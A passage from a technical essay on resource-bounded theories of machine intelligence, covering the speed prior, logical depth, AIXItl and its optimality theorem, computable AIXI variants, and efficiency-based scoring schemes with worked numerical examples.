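Each bit of a program thus lowers the probability twice, because the toss has to come out right and the time is halved. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proved that a program's contribution to the speed prior is 2^(−2·length(p)) / time(p), apart from a constant factor. They also defined a variant, S_Kt, that counts the length only once. The difference matters for programs like those of A and B:

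| Rule | A (100 bits, 2^10 steps) | B (60 bits, 2^60 steps) | Larger contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's prior | 2^−100 | 2^−60 | B, by 2^40 |
| Speed prior | 2^−210 | 2^−180 | B, by 2^30 |
| S_Kt | 2^−110 | 2^−120 | A, by 2^10 |

In this example, the original speed prior still gives the slow program a billion times as much weight as the fast one. Speed outweighs program length only for long sequences. As a sequence grows, the length of a program that prints it stays fixed but its running time increases, so the slower programs' share of the total weight shrinks towards zero. Filan and colleagues proved this for S_Kt, as Schmidhuber had for his own prior.

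They also studied how well the two priors predict. A predictor sees a sequence one bit at a time, guesses the next bit and suffers a loss between 0 and 1. Its rival knows the true probabilities and has an expected total loss of L after n bits. For S_Kt, the extra loss is at most

2D + 2√(L·D), where D grows no faster than log n.

This bound holds for every source whose probabilities some program can estimate, up to a constant factor, in polynomial time. L is at most n, so the extra loss grows no faster than √(n log n). That is about 3,700 for a million bits (using natural logarithms), though the bound also contains constants that depend on the source. If the sequence involves no chance, L is 0 and the number of errors grows only like log n, about 14 for a million bits.

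For the original speed prior, Filan and colleagues could prove only the result for deterministic sequences, because the prior penalizes program length twice. A program that prints a million coin tosses has to contain nearly a million bits, and counting them twice makes the bound on extra loss grow in proportion to n, so the bound guarantees nothing. They suspect that the prior actually fails to match S_Kt on sequences that involve chance.

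The better predictor takes longer to compute, at least according to the known upper bounds on approximating each prior:

| Input | Speed prior | S_Kt |
|---|---|---|
| Any string | Exponential time | Doubly exponential time |
| A sequence that some program computes in polynomial time | Polynomial time | Exponential time |

Doubly exponential time grows like 2^(2^n), which for only ten bits is a number with 309 digits.

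Neither prior can always be approximated in polynomial time. The proof resembles the proof that AIXI is uncomputable. If a program could calculate S_Kt in polynomial time, another program could use it to produce a sequence in which each bit is the one to which S_Kt assigns the lower probability. This sequence would also take only polynomial time to compute, so a predictor using S_Kt should make few errors on it, but it would get every bit wrong. A method that learns every polynomial-time sequence therefore cannot run in polynomial time. Vladimir Vovk had earlier found a predictor that runs in polynomial time, but its user has to choose a polynomial in advance, and it can fail on sources that need more time than that polynomial allows.

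### Logical depth

Kt combines length and time in one number, so a high value does not indicate which of the two is responsible. For example, a program can store and print a random string of 1,000 bits in about 2^10 steps, while the best program for another string might have 950 bits and run for 2^60 steps. Ignoring small constants, both strings have a Kt of 1,010, even though the first has no pattern to find and the second results from a long calculation.

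Charles Bennett's logical depth distinguishes the two strings. The depth of a string is the shortest running time of any program that outputs it and is at most s bits longer than the shortest such program. The random string has a depth of only about 2^10, while the other has a depth of 2^60, provided that no program within the margin s is faster. Sunehag's chess endgame table is also deep.

The margin is necessary because one extra bit can sometimes save a great deal of time. If a string has both a 60-bit program that takes 2^60 steps and a 100-bit program that takes 2^10, its depth is 2^60 for a margin of 10 bits and 2^10 for a margin of 40. (Sunehag's work-bounded complexity fixes the amount of work instead and looks for the shortest input.)

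Depth also obeys a "slow growth law", which the blog post *what increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012) describes. A fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability. Depth therefore indicates a long history of computation, whereas a high K may indicate only noise. Weighting by Kt reduces the influence of deep environments in particular, because Kt exceeds K by 60 bits for an environment that runs for 2^60 steps but by only 10 bits for one that runs for 2^10.

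### Changing the weights in Υ

Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, put the running time of environments into the Legg–Hutter formula. They replace K(μ) with

l(μ) + log τ(μ)

where l(μ) is the length of a description of the environment and τ(μ) is the expected time needed to compute one episode. The description need not be the shortest possible, so nobody has to search for a shorter one. They also mention rewriting the whole definition with the speed prior, but they choose to limit the environments to games.

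In a June 2007 comment on a blog post about Υ, Legg similarly wrote that the measure would have to be estimated and that he would replace Kolmogorov complexity with a resource-bounded measure. This is compatible with his argument against limits in the definition of intelligence, because he was discussing how to estimate Υ and because the limit applies to the environment, not the agent. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe's anytime intelligence test also uses Kt.

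An environment's running time can depend on what the agent does. For example, Schaul and colleagues describe a physical simulation that takes longer when the agent jumps into a liquid. They define τ as the running time with an agent that acts at random, and argue that the agent's actions matter less as environments become more complex. In some environments, though, τ can be far lower than the running time with a skilled agent. Suppose a game starts a billion-step simulation only after 20 correct yes-or-no choices in a row. A skilled player triggers the simulation every time, but a random agent triggers it about once in a million episodes, so the simulation adds only about 950 steps to τ.

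Weighting environments by Kt replaces an uncomputable weight with one that people can calculate or approximate, but it does not solve the problem of badly chosen reference machines. Adding Leike and Hutter's "hell" to an environment, as a punishment for deviating from some fast policy, takes little extra running time. If such environments have shorter programs than ordinary ones on some reference machine, they would therefore also have a lower Kt on that machine.

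### Whether the world is cheap to compute

One objection to this weighting is that the world may not be quick to compute, but Schmidhuber argues in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* that it probably is. He imagines a "Great Programmer" who simulates all possible universes with limited resources. The programmer would use FAST, the most efficient method, and observers would most likely find themselves in universes computed by short, fast programs.

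Schmidhuber predicts from this that events that appear random, such as the moment when a neutron decays, follow from a short and fast pseudorandom generator, so the decays of distant neutrons might be correlated. He acknowledges that his predictions go against mainstream physics and suggests that evidence is missing because nobody has looked for it systematically. The argument offers little independent support for the speed prior, because the assumption that the programmer's resources are limited already contains the preference for worlds that take little computation.

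How serious the objection is depends on what the weights are for. If they are an agent's initial beliefs, evidence can often correct a mistaken preference for fast environments. An environment that needs 2^60 steps starts with a penalty of 60 bits compared with K, and makes this up after correctly predicting 60 bits to which its rivals each assign probability 1/2. However, the penalty keeps growing if the environment slows down as it runs, and the guarantees for S_Kt cover only sources that a program can estimate in polynomial time.

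If the weights are used in a test, the environments' computation times do not have to resemble the real world's. The environments have to be fast enough to run, and B, which takes 37 years, is not. The drawback is that we can then infer little from the score about how an agent would perform in deep environments.

### The agent's own computation

Changing the weights does not limit the agent's own computation, and an environment that takes little computation to run can take an enormous amount to solve. Suppose an environment generates a secret key of 100 bits, scrambles it with a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse, shows the result and rewards the agent for naming the key. The environment needs few steps, so its Kt can be low. An agent that tries every key at a billion per second could take 40 trillion years and would still get full reward for answering in the first cycle.

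In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) apply Levin's trade-off to the solver instead. They treat a language model as a random process that writes its reasoning one token at a time, and define the "proper time" of a solution as the number of steps divided by the probability that the model takes them. If a model guesses the first 10 bits of a 20-bit key and searches through the rest, it needs 2^10 steps but guesses correctly with probability 2^−10, so the proper time is 2^20, the same as for trying every key. The logarithm of the proper time has the same form as Kt, with the negative log probability of the reasoning in place of the program's length.

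Training can shorten the proper time by making useful reasoning more probable. Achille and Soatto prove that the logarithm of the maximum speed-up equals the algorithmic information that the training data share with the solution. Forty shared bits could therefore make a solver up to 2^40 times faster. Their theory covers only tasks whose answers can be checked, such as writing code that must pass tests. A solver with unlimited time can succeed on these tasks by brute force without learning anything, so Achille and Soatto propose measuring intelligence by success per unit of time or computation.

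## Limiting the agent's program length and thinking time

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007) rejects the obvious way to make AIXI computable, which is to let it consider only environments whose programs have at most l bits and run for at most t steps. Hutter expected the resulting agent to outperform any rival that assumes one of these environments and searches all possible futures by brute force, but this would prove little because such rivals are weak. For example, a chess program that examines every line of play within a reasonable time plays very poorly.

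Hutter's agent AIXItl runs agent programs of at most l bits for at most t steps per cycle, and performs the action of the program that can justify the highest expected reward. In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, Hutter (2000) had already argued that the most anyone can realistically hope for is an agent that matches every program within such limits but is slower by a constant factor.

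### How AIXItl chooses an action

In each cycle, every candidate program outputs an action and a number w, its estimate of its own expected future reward. The expectation is over AIXI's weighted mixture of all environments that fit the history so far. At the start of the agent's life, the true expected reward is essentially the program's universal intelligence, Υ.

No program can calculate this value exactly in general, but a program can calculate a lower bound on it. Suppose it simulates only the three environments from the earlier example, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits, and earns 0.6 in each. It can then report the weighted total, 0.094, as a lower bound. Rewards in Hutter's scheme are never negative, so the environments it has not simulated can only add to the true value.

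Without a check, a program could act at random and claim a value of a million. AIXItl excludes such programs by requiring a mathematical proof that the program never overstates its value:

w_k(p) ≤ V_k(p) for every cycle k and every possible history

Here w_k(p) is program p's estimate of its own value in cycle k, and V_k(p) is the expected reward under the mixture if p controls the agent from cycle k onwards. The estimate may be lower than V_k(p) by any amount.

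AIXItl carries out steps 1 to 3 once, as a setup phase, and then repeats steps 4 to 6 in every cycle:

1. It generates every string of l_P bits, checks which of them are valid proofs that some program never overstates its value, and keeps those programs.
2. It discards all programs longer than l bits.
3. It adds a timer to each remaining program. If the program has not finished after t steps in a cycle, the timer stops it and enters a claim of 0.
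4. It runs all remaining programs on the history so far.
5. It performs the action of the program with the highest claim.
6. It receives the next percept.

The programs keep their working data between cycles, so they don't have to start again each time. Their input includes the actions that AIXItl actually took, since a program that would have acted differently in the first ten cycles may still propose the best action in the eleventh.

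Hutter compares this to a person who thinks of several reactions, estimates the consequences of each and picks the best. People do not prove their estimates, however, and AIXItl finds its proofs by blind search. (Schmidhuber's Gödel machine also searches for proofs, but about changes to its own code.)

### The cost of setup and the cost of a cycle

Suppose that l is 100 bits, t is a million steps, and proofs may have 1,000 bits. This is a very modest allowance for proofs, since 1,000 bits hold only 125 characters of ordinary text. Ignoring constant factors, AIXItl then needs the following amounts of computation:

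| Phase | Order of growth | Steps in this example | Time at 10^18 steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, once | l_P² · 2^l_P | 1.1 × 10^307 | 3 × 10^281 years |
| Each cycle | t · 2^l | 1.3 × 10^36 | 40 billion years |

The fastest supercomputers run at roughly 10^18 steps per second, and 40 billion years is about three times the age of the universe. The factor 2^l arises because AIXItl may have to run every program of up to l bits, much as Levin search does. To act once per second on the same computer, AIXItl would have to limit its programs to 39 bits, or about five characters.

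Hutter accepts the factor 2^l as a known drawback of methods that try all programs, and he points out that the long setup makes the time per cycle less meaningful. In the example, the cycles would take more total computation than the setup only after about 10^271 cycles, so a measurement that starts at the first cycle leaves out nearly all the computation. Whether the setup counts as the agent's own computation depends on the system boundary, as with the chess endgame table. Hutter notes that, in theory, AIXItl could use a long enough setup to find the prime factors of a public encryption key, after which it could easily decrypt messages.

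### What the optimality theorem compares

Hutter's theorem covers any program p that meets four conditions:

- p outputs a claim and an action in every cycle;
- p has at most l bits;
- p takes at most t steps per cycle;
- a proof of at most l_P bits shows that p never overstates its value.

The theorem is that AIXItl is "effectively more or equally intelligent" than any such p. Hutter counts one program as effectively at least as intelligent as another if its claim is at least as high in every cycle and after every history. The theorem follows almost directly from the algorithm, because AIXItl always adopts the highest claim of any program that meets the conditions.

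This is much weaker than being the best agent within the limits. Consider three programs that all satisfy the limits on length and time:

| Program | True expected reward | Claim | Proof of at most l_P bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.20 | Yes |
| B | 0.50 | 0.40 | Yes |
| C | 0.95 | 0.90 | No |

AIXItl acts on B. The theorem holds because B's claim of 0.40 is the highest among programs with a proof, but A and C would each earn nearly twice as much. A chooses good actions but does not justify them well. C never overstates its value, but the proof of this is too long or does not exist.

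Hutter lists both problems among the limitations of his result. He doubts that sophisticated programs can produce good actions without some process of justification, but he concedes that this process might not translate into a provable estimate of reward. Judging by chess programs, it often doesn't. They justify their moves, in a way, by scoring positions, but the scores are sometimes too optimistic. A program that used such scores as its claims would fail the test, even if it played well.

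AIXItl can also receive less reward than it claims. Suppose program p starts a plan worth 0.8 and claims 0.8 in the first cycle, but claims 0 in the second, although the plan is still worth 0.8. The conditions allow this. If a rival then claims 0.1 and no other program can justify a higher claim, AIXItl switches to the rival, abandons the plan and may end up with only 0.1. Hutter raises a related concern that a program may steer the environment into a situation that only it can handle. He compares switching programs at that point to taking over another player's chess game halfway through, and expects less trouble in environments that consist of separate episodes.

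AIXItl also uses more computation than each rival in the comparison, t · 2^l steps per cycle instead of t. The theorem does not compare AIXItl with a single program that has 10^36 steps per cycle. Hutter expects AIXItl's behaviour to approach AIXI's, in some sense, as all three limits grow, but for fixed limits the theorem guarantees only the highest provable claim.

### A game that AIXItl may never learn

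A forum post, *How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning*, describes a game in which the demand for proof might prevent AIXItl from learning a trivial strategy. In each round, the player sees a 512-bit string h and presses button 0, which pays nothing, or button 1, which pays a dollar. The player then sees a 256-bit string s that SHA-512 turns into h. SHA-512 is a hash function, quick to compute but extremely hard to reverse. Trying every possible s would take about 10^77 attempts.

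The strings have no effect on the payment, so the player should always press 1. But they affect which models of the game fit the history best. A model that stores s and calculates h from it needs 256 bits per round, while a model that treats the two strings as unrelated needs 768. Shorter models have more weight, so the hash model dominates after a few rounds. AIXI has unlimited computation, so it can check that the new h is also a hash. The post predicts that AIXI will press 1 in most rounds.

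In every new round, AIXItl has seen the new h but not the new s. At most one in 10^77 strings of 512 bits is the hash of a 256-bit string, and no program can find s by search in a million steps. A program therefore cannot prove that the hash model fits the new h, so its claim cannot include the rewards that this model predicts.

AIXItl can still use models in which all earlier strings were hashes and the current h is a random exception. One such model leaves the payments unchanged, while another also reverses them in the exceptional round, so that button 0 pays. The second model seems more complicated, but on some reference machines it may have the shorter program, and then AIXItl presses 0. The same choice arises in the next round, with that round as the exception. AIXItl cannot correct the mistake from experience, because the two models make the same predictions for every completed round.

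This argument is informal. The author admits having no proof that AIXI would do well, and the conclusion about AIXItl assumes no other models affect the choice. One commenter objected that the hashes are irrelevant to the payments, so an agent that fails in this game would also fail if both strings were random noise. That does not follow, because with random noise a single model covers every round, including the current one, and no program has to prove anything about the new h. The author replied that a player who learned that h was not a valid hash would have good reason to suspect the game had changed. In the author's view, AIXItl treats the lack of a proof as such a discovery.

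The example needs an unfavourable reference machine, as does Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, which makes AIXI itself fail. But if the author is right, AIXI would learn this game on the same machine, so AIXItl fails because of how it treats unproved mathematical facts. A person who had seen a thousand hashes in a row would think the next string was very likely a hash too. AIXItl cannot give such a statement a probability, and can use it only if it has a proof.

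### Computable agents with no limit on length

A fixed limit on program length may be a problem for an agent in a universe of unknown size. Katayama (2019) constructs agents without this limit in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*. Like AIXI, these agents average over environments and plan ahead. Katayama makes the calculation finite by removing three obstacles.

The first obstacle is that an environment's program may run forever without producing a percept. Katayama therefore describes environments only in languages whose valid programs always finish, such as typed lambda calculi, a family of simple formal programming languages.

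The second is that there are infinitely many environments to add up. But longer programs have less weight, so the agent can stop once the remaining ones no longer matter. If two actions have values of 0.62 and 0.55 so far, and all the remaining environments together could add at most 0.05 to either, the first action must be better. Katayama proves that an agent can calculate any action's value to any desired precision this way.

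The third obstacle is exact ties between actions, which are also a problem for AIXI. Katayama subtracts a tiny random amount from the weight of each environment, so that accidental ties have probability zero. He proves that, with this change, the agent's choice of action is computable with probability 1.

The paper's title claims more than these theorems support. AIXItl limits the length and running time of agent programs, but Katayama describes it as limiting those of environment programs, a design Hutter rejected because it plans by brute force. Katayama's agents cover more environments than that design, since a terminating language can simulate a Turing machine with any fixed time limit, but this does not show that they would earn more reward than AIXItl.

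The theorems also guarantee only that the agent eventually finishes its calculation. If there is a deadline, the agent can choose at random among the actions still tied for best at the precision it has reached. Katayama thinks it would still do better than AIXItl, because it can skip long environment programs when short ones are enough to determine the choice, but he doesn't prove this. He concedes that the agent has to simulate the environment many times in every cycle.

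### Why a powerful predictor cannot be simple

Katayama's agents and AIXItl are both computable, so neither can succeed in every computable environment. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, showed how complex a computable predictor must be to learn a given range of sequences. In his definition, a predictor learns a sequence of bits if it makes only finitely many mistakes, however much time and memory it uses.

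Legg proved that a predictor that can learn every sequence with a Kolmogorov complexity of up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n, apart from a constant. The proof has three steps:

1. For any predictor p, construct a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the one that p predicts, as in the proof about S_Kt.
2. A program for the sequence needs only a copy of p and a few instructions for reversing its output, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than p.
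3. If p can learn all sequences up to complexity n, this sequence must have a complexity above n. Then p must have a complexity of at least about n as well.

A simple predictor can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that always predicts 0 will eventually be right about any sequence that becomes all zeros after some point, no matter how complex the beginning is. The theorem applies only to predictors that have to learn all sequences up to a given complexity.

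Legg also proved that a predictor for this task does not need to be much more complex than n. For n = 100, about 114 bits plus a constant are enough. This predictor stores the number of programs of up to 100 bits that keep printing forever, runs all programs of up to 100 bits until that many have printed enough, and predicts from the ones that match the sequence so far. But no algorithm can calculate the stored number for every n, so no general method can build these predictors.

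AIXItl is itself a short program. According to Hutter, its length is a fixed amount for the logic and the rest of the code, plus a term that grows only with the logarithm of l · t · l_P, which is about 37 bits in the example above. Making both l and l_P ten thousand times larger would add only about 27 bits. For large l, AIXItl therefore cannot learn every sequence of complexity up to l, even though it considers all programs of that length. For example, it fails on the sequence produced by running AIXItl and reversing each prediction. Producing one bit of this sequence takes a whole AIXItl cycle, far more than t steps, so this failure does not contradict Hutter's theorem.

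Legg notes that his result also holds for measures of complexity that count time or memory, as long as reversing one bit adds little to the complexity. Letting the predictor guess at random doesn't help much either, because some sequences keep its accuracy close to 50%.

### Monte Carlo AIXI and its successors

AIXItl was far too slow to run, so researchers who wanted a working agent had to approximate AIXI more crudely. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) presented what they called the first computationally feasible approximation, which replaced both of AIXI's main operations, planning and learning, with faster methods.

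Exact planning requires the agent to work through every possible future. With two actions and four percepts, each cycle has eight possible outcomes, so looking 20 cycles ahead means considering 8^20, or about 10^18, futures, and looking 40 cycles ahead means considering about 1.3 × 10^36. Veness and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which samples some of these futures and estimates their value. Given enough time, the estimates converge to the true values.

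For learning, "A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" replaces the mixture of all computable environments with an extended version of context tree weighting, which predicts the next bits from the most recent ones by averaging over many possible rules about how much of the recent past matters. The paper reports encouraging results on a range of tasks that involve chance and hidden information.

Using a smaller set of models narrows the range of environments the agent can handle. Veness and colleagues restate a theorem that limits the total squared error of AIXI's predictions, over its whole life, to K(μ) · ln 2, where K(μ) is the environment's complexity in bits. For a complexity of 100 bits, the limit is about 69. A smaller set of models has a similar guarantee only if it contains a good model of the environment. Katayama objects that context tree weighting is essentially a table of past contexts,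 and that tables cannot generalise. An agent that uses it would have difficulty with an environment whose percepts result from a long calculation, even if the program for that calculation were short.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) presents AIQI, an agent that chooses actions without modeling the environment or simulating futures. For each available action, it predicts its own total discounted reward over the next H cycles. It then takes the action with the highest prediction, except when it occasionally acts at random. With a discount factor of 0.95, the first 90 cycles carry 99% of the total weight given to future rewards.

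Kim and Lee prove that AIQI eventually comes within any chosen margin of optimal performance if its set of possible predictors includes the correct one. This condition is hard to meet because the correct predictions depend on AIQI's behaviour, which in turn depends on the predictors. Their theoretical solution is a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that can consult it. No ordinary program can fully replace this oracle. They also ran experiments with a computable approximation. The theorem gives no upper limit on how many cycles or computation steps AIQI needs before it performs well.

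Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Hutter and Legg, report in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that some algorithms approximate AIXI and are guaranteed to improve with more computation, but that brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for linear gains in intelligence. In AIXItl, for example, raising the length limit l from 100 to 110 bits makes each cycle take 1,024 times as much computation. The researchers describe more sophisticated versions, such as Monte Carlo AIXI, as an active area of research, but say that practical algorithms that scale remain elusive.

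Genewein and colleagues also suggest that large language models are another way to approximate part of AIXI. A network that learns to predict enormous amounts of text also learns to compress it, and they regard this training as a resource-bounded approximation of AIXI's universal predictor. Adding search and planning would bring the system closer to a general agent. They say these arguments are neither complete nor conclusive, and note that current models still have practical limits in continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning.

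## Charging the agent for the computation it uses

AIXItl has a fixed allowance of computation, and Hutter's theorem gives a program no credit for using less of it. Other theories put the agent's computation into the score itself. Three simple agents show how much depends on the way they do this:

| Agent | Reward | Work needed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 unit |
| B | 0.9 | 10 units |
| C | 0.01 | 0.001 units |

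All three agents face the same task. An agent earns nothing until it finishes computing, and none of them can earn more by working longer. C does little more than guess quickly. Υ depends only on the rewards, so it ranks B highest.

### Why the charge applies to programs

Υ scores policies, and a policy has no running time. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) proves a general theorem about this. The paper calls any set of programs a trait. A trait is semantic if membership depends only on the function a program computes, and syntactic otherwise. For example, playing perfect chess is a semantic trait, while having exactly 20 internal states is a syntactic one.

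According to the theorem, every trait that limits a resource such as time or memory is syntactic, provided that at least one program has the trait. Suppose every program with a certain trait takes at most a million steps. If we add an idle loop of a million steps to one of these programs, the new program computes the same function but exceeds the limit, so it lacks the trait. The same argument works for higher limits, with a longer loop, and for any other resource that a program can always waste.

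Fox uses the theorem against an argument by Alfonseca and colleagues that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary machine is intelligent. Their argument relies on Rice's theorem, under which no algorithm can decide a semantic trait unless all programs have it or none do. If the definition of intelligence includes a time limit, intelligence is not a semantic trait and Rice's theorem does not apply. This leaves open whether intelligence is decidable, because some non-semantic traits are undecidable too.

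Fox conjectures that intelligence includes a time limit, and asks readers to imagine a ChatGPT that takes a year to answer each query. People would plausibly think it less intelligent because it is so slow. The example supports counting speed, but it does not quite support the conjecture, because Fox's definition allows any computable limit and the slow ChatGPT would meet a limit of one year per answer.

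### Dividing achievement by resources

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a measure called efficient pragmatic general intelligence. Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, starts from a more flexible version of Υ that separates goals from environments and leaves the weights of both open. He then divides by the resources the agent uses:

Π_Eff(π) = Σ ν(μ) · γ(g, μ) · τ(g, μ, T) · V(π, μ, g, T) · η(Q) / Q

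The sum covers every environment μ, goal g, period T and amount of resources Q. The environment has weight ν(μ), and the goal has weight γ(g, μ) in that environment. The factor τ is 1 if T is a sensible length of time for judging the goal, and 0 otherwise. The agent's expected reward over the period is V, and the probability that the agent uses Q units of resources is η(Q). For simplicity, Goertzel combines time, memory and energy into the single number Q.

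With one task and a fixed amount of computation, the formula reduces to V/Q. A then scores 0.5 and B scores 0.09, but C scores 10. Schaul and colleagues had already called this kind of score "seriously flawed" because it favours what they call hyperactive agents, which act at random but extremely fast. Dividing by the tiny amount of computation they use turns a tiny reward into a high score.

The ratio gives the right ranking when work is divisible and rewards add up. With 10 units of work, B could do the task once and earn 0.9, A could do it ten times and earn 5, and C could do it ten thousand times and earn 100. C would be the best choice for sorting letters if the reward counted the letters sorted, but not for diagnosing one patient, because ten thousand quick guesses would not add up to a good diagnosis.

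Goertzel's formula has another weakness when an agent's resource use varies, because it multiplies the average reward by the average of 1/Q. Suppose an agent always uses 100 units of resources and earns a reward of 1, which gives it a score of 0.01. If it instead gives up after 1 unit in half of its attempts and earns nothing in those, its average reward falls to 0.5, but the average of 1/Q rises to 0.505. Its score therefore rises to about 0.25, roughly 25 times what it was. Calculating V/Q for each attempt and then averaging would lower the score to 0.005 instead.

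A gentler denominator gets rid of hyperactive agents. Jiang (2026), in *CPR-IE*, divides a measure of compression and prediction by a power of 1 + ln(1 + T/T₀), where T is the agent's resource use and T₀ is a reference amount. The denominator never falls below 1, so an agent cannot inflate its score by using almost nothing. If we use reward as the measure of achievement and set all exponents to 1, the three agents score as follows:

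| Reference amount T₀ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| 10 units | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.01 |

C now comes last, but the order of A and B depends on T₀. Jiang presents the score as a measure of efficiency and says it does not define intelligence.

Subtracting a charge for computation from the reward has a similar effect. With a charge of 0.01 per unit of work, B scores 0.8 and A scores 0.49. With a charge of 0.1, A scores 0.4 and B scores −0.1. C ranks first only if the charge exceeds about 0.49 per unit, which leaves A with almost no reward. Someone still has to set the charge, and that choice determines whether A or B ranks higher.

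### Scoring within a fixed budget

Schaul and colleagues prefer to give every agent the same time budget and measure the reward it earns within it. They suggest measuring time in processor instructions, so that the result depends as little as possible on the hardware. With a budget of 10 units or more, B wins. Between 1 and 10 units, B cannot finish and A wins. Below 1 unit, only C finishes.

Their procedure divides the budget into a learning phase and an evaluation phase:

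1. The agent practises for as long as it likes, and its rewards do not count.
2. The agent decides when to switch to evaluation. It cannot switch back, and the environment starts afresh.
3. The score is the average reward of the episodes the agent completes after switching. An agent that never switches scores zero.

Using the average reward as the score keeps hyperactive agents from winning. If the score were the total reward, it would equal the budget multiplied by V/Q, and C would come first again.

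Attempts in the learning phase don't count toward the score. If they did, an agent would have to be so careful that it might learn too little about the environment. If the score instead measured improvement between early and late attempts, an agent could raise it by failing on purpose at first. Letting the agent choose when to switch from learning to scored attempts avoids both problems and allows comparisons between very different designs. An agent that reasons but doesn't learn can skip the learning phase, while one that evolves its policy can use most of the budget on quick trials.

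The choice of budget still determines the winner. Schaul and colleagues also describe a scheme that mixes budgets. Half of the evaluations use a starting budget, a quarter use twice as much, an eighth use four times as much, and so on. Doubling the budget therefore halves its weight, just as doubling an environment's running time halves its weight under Kt. In the long run, the agents in the example would have these average scores:

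| Starting budget | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 units | 0.0005 | 0.00005 | 0.01 |
| 1 unit | 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.01 |
| 10 units | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.01 |

Each agent comes first for one of the three starting budgets, so the scheme moves the decision from the budget to the starting budget.

### Performance at every budget

Sunehag reports the whole curve of performance against work rather than a single point on it. His definitions fix the task, the rule for counting work, and the system's starting state, which includes its program and stored data. Besides the task, the system may receive a task input, such as a hint.

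- The input bound is the maximum length of the task input.
- The least work for a performance level is the smallest amount of work with which the system can reach that level, given the most helpful input within the input bound. If no such input is enough, the least work is infinite.
- The grasp of the system at a given work budget and input bound is the set of performance levels it can reach within both.
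- The work-bounded complexity of a level is the length of the shortest input with which the system can reach it within a given work budget.

If the three agents receive no task input, their least work is:

| Performance level | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 10 | infinite |
| 0.9 | infinite | 10 | infinite |

One system grasp-dominates another over a range of budgets if, at every budget in the range, it can reach every level that the other can reach. Over all budgets, this means that it needs no more work than the other to reach any level the other can reach. A dominates B at budgets below 10 units, and B dominates A from 10 units upwards, so neither dominates the other over all budgets. Neither of them dominates C, because only C earns anything for less than 1 unit. A new agent that earned 0.9 for 1 unit would dominate A and B, but still not C.

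We can read the other scores off these curves. A score for a fixed budget is the height of the curve at that budget. The ratio V/Q is the slope of the line from the origin to a point on the curve. This line is very steep for C because its point is so close to the vertical axis. Υ sets no limit on work, so its V is the height the curve finally reaches.

### Hints that replace work

The input bound is necessary because information can replace work. In an example by Sunehag, a system has to find a string of n bits, and a checking program accepts only the right one. The system receives the first few bits as a hint and tests every string that begins with them, in order. If the right string is the last on the list, the least work is 2^(n − λ) tests for an input bound of λ bits. For n = 30, this gives:

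| Input bound | Tests |
|---|---|
| 0 bits | 1,073,741,824 |
| 10 bits | 1,048,576 |
| 20 bits | 1,024 |
| 30 bits | 1 |

Each extra bit of hint halves the search. The work-bounded complexity is the number of hint bits the system needs to finish the search within its budget. With a budget of a million tests, it needs 11 bits, since 10 would leave slightly more than a million candidates. With a budget of a thousand tests, it needs 21. The same string is therefore more complex for a system that can do less work. The string's Kolmogorov complexity, given the checking program, is low whatever the budget, because a short program can carry out the whole search (the string has high logical depth). These numbers apply only to this search procedure, and a better method might need fewer tests.

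Two systems can be compared only under the same limit on input size, and the limit has to be small. If the input can hold the whole answer, a system may only need to copy that answer. For example, a chess engine with an endgame table has an advantage over one without, but the advantage disappears if both receive the best move as a hint.

Least work can also hide differences in reliability between systems that rely on chance. A language model picks each token partly at random, so it may be able to produce a correct answer but rarely do so. Sunehag compares two states of a model that have the same least work for producing a correct answer if the input dictates which tokens to choose. Without that help, one state succeeds in 1/10 of its attempts and the other in 2/5.

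He therefore defines the reliable work budget as the smallest budget that gives a required probability of success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. To reach 90%, the weaker state needs 22 attempts and the stronger one needs 5:

1 − 0.9^22 ≈ 0.902 and 1 − 0.6^5 ≈ 0.922

With 21 and 4 attempts, the probabilities would be only 0.891 and 0.870. The gap between the states depends on the reliability required. Reaching 99% takes 44 and 10 attempts, but one attempt is enough for 10% in both states. Average work until success within one run would not work as an alternative, because Sunehag assigns infinite work to a failed run, so even a small chance of failure would make the average infinite.

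### The system boundary

Applying any of these measures requires first deciding what belongs to the agent. A language model often runs inside a controller, a program that writes its prompts, checks its answers and determines whether to retry. The agent is charged for the controller's computation only if the controller is counted as part of the agent. In that case, the controller's prompts are internal products of the agent; otherwise, they are part of the task input.

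Suppose a controller does work equal to 5 million tests to find the first 10 bits of the 30-bit string, and a model then searches for the rest. The system needs about 1 million tests and a 10-bit input under the narrow boundary, or about 6 million tests and no input under the wide one. Both descriptions are accurate, but comparing one system's narrow figure with another's wide figure would be misleading. Sunehag finds the same ambiguity in everyday claims about what a model knows, which can refer to the model's weights or to the model together with its controller.

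Stored results raise the same problem over time, because they shift cost from use to preparation. Suppose someone spends 90 units of work on a table that lets B answer in 1 unit instead of 10. If the evaluation starts after the table is finished, B earns 0.9 for 1 unit and dominates A. If the evaluation includes the preparation, the result depends on how many tasks share it:

| Tasks | Total work without the table | Total work with the table | Reward per unit with the table |
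|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 91 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 0.09 |
| 113 | 1,130 | 203 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,090 | 0.83 |

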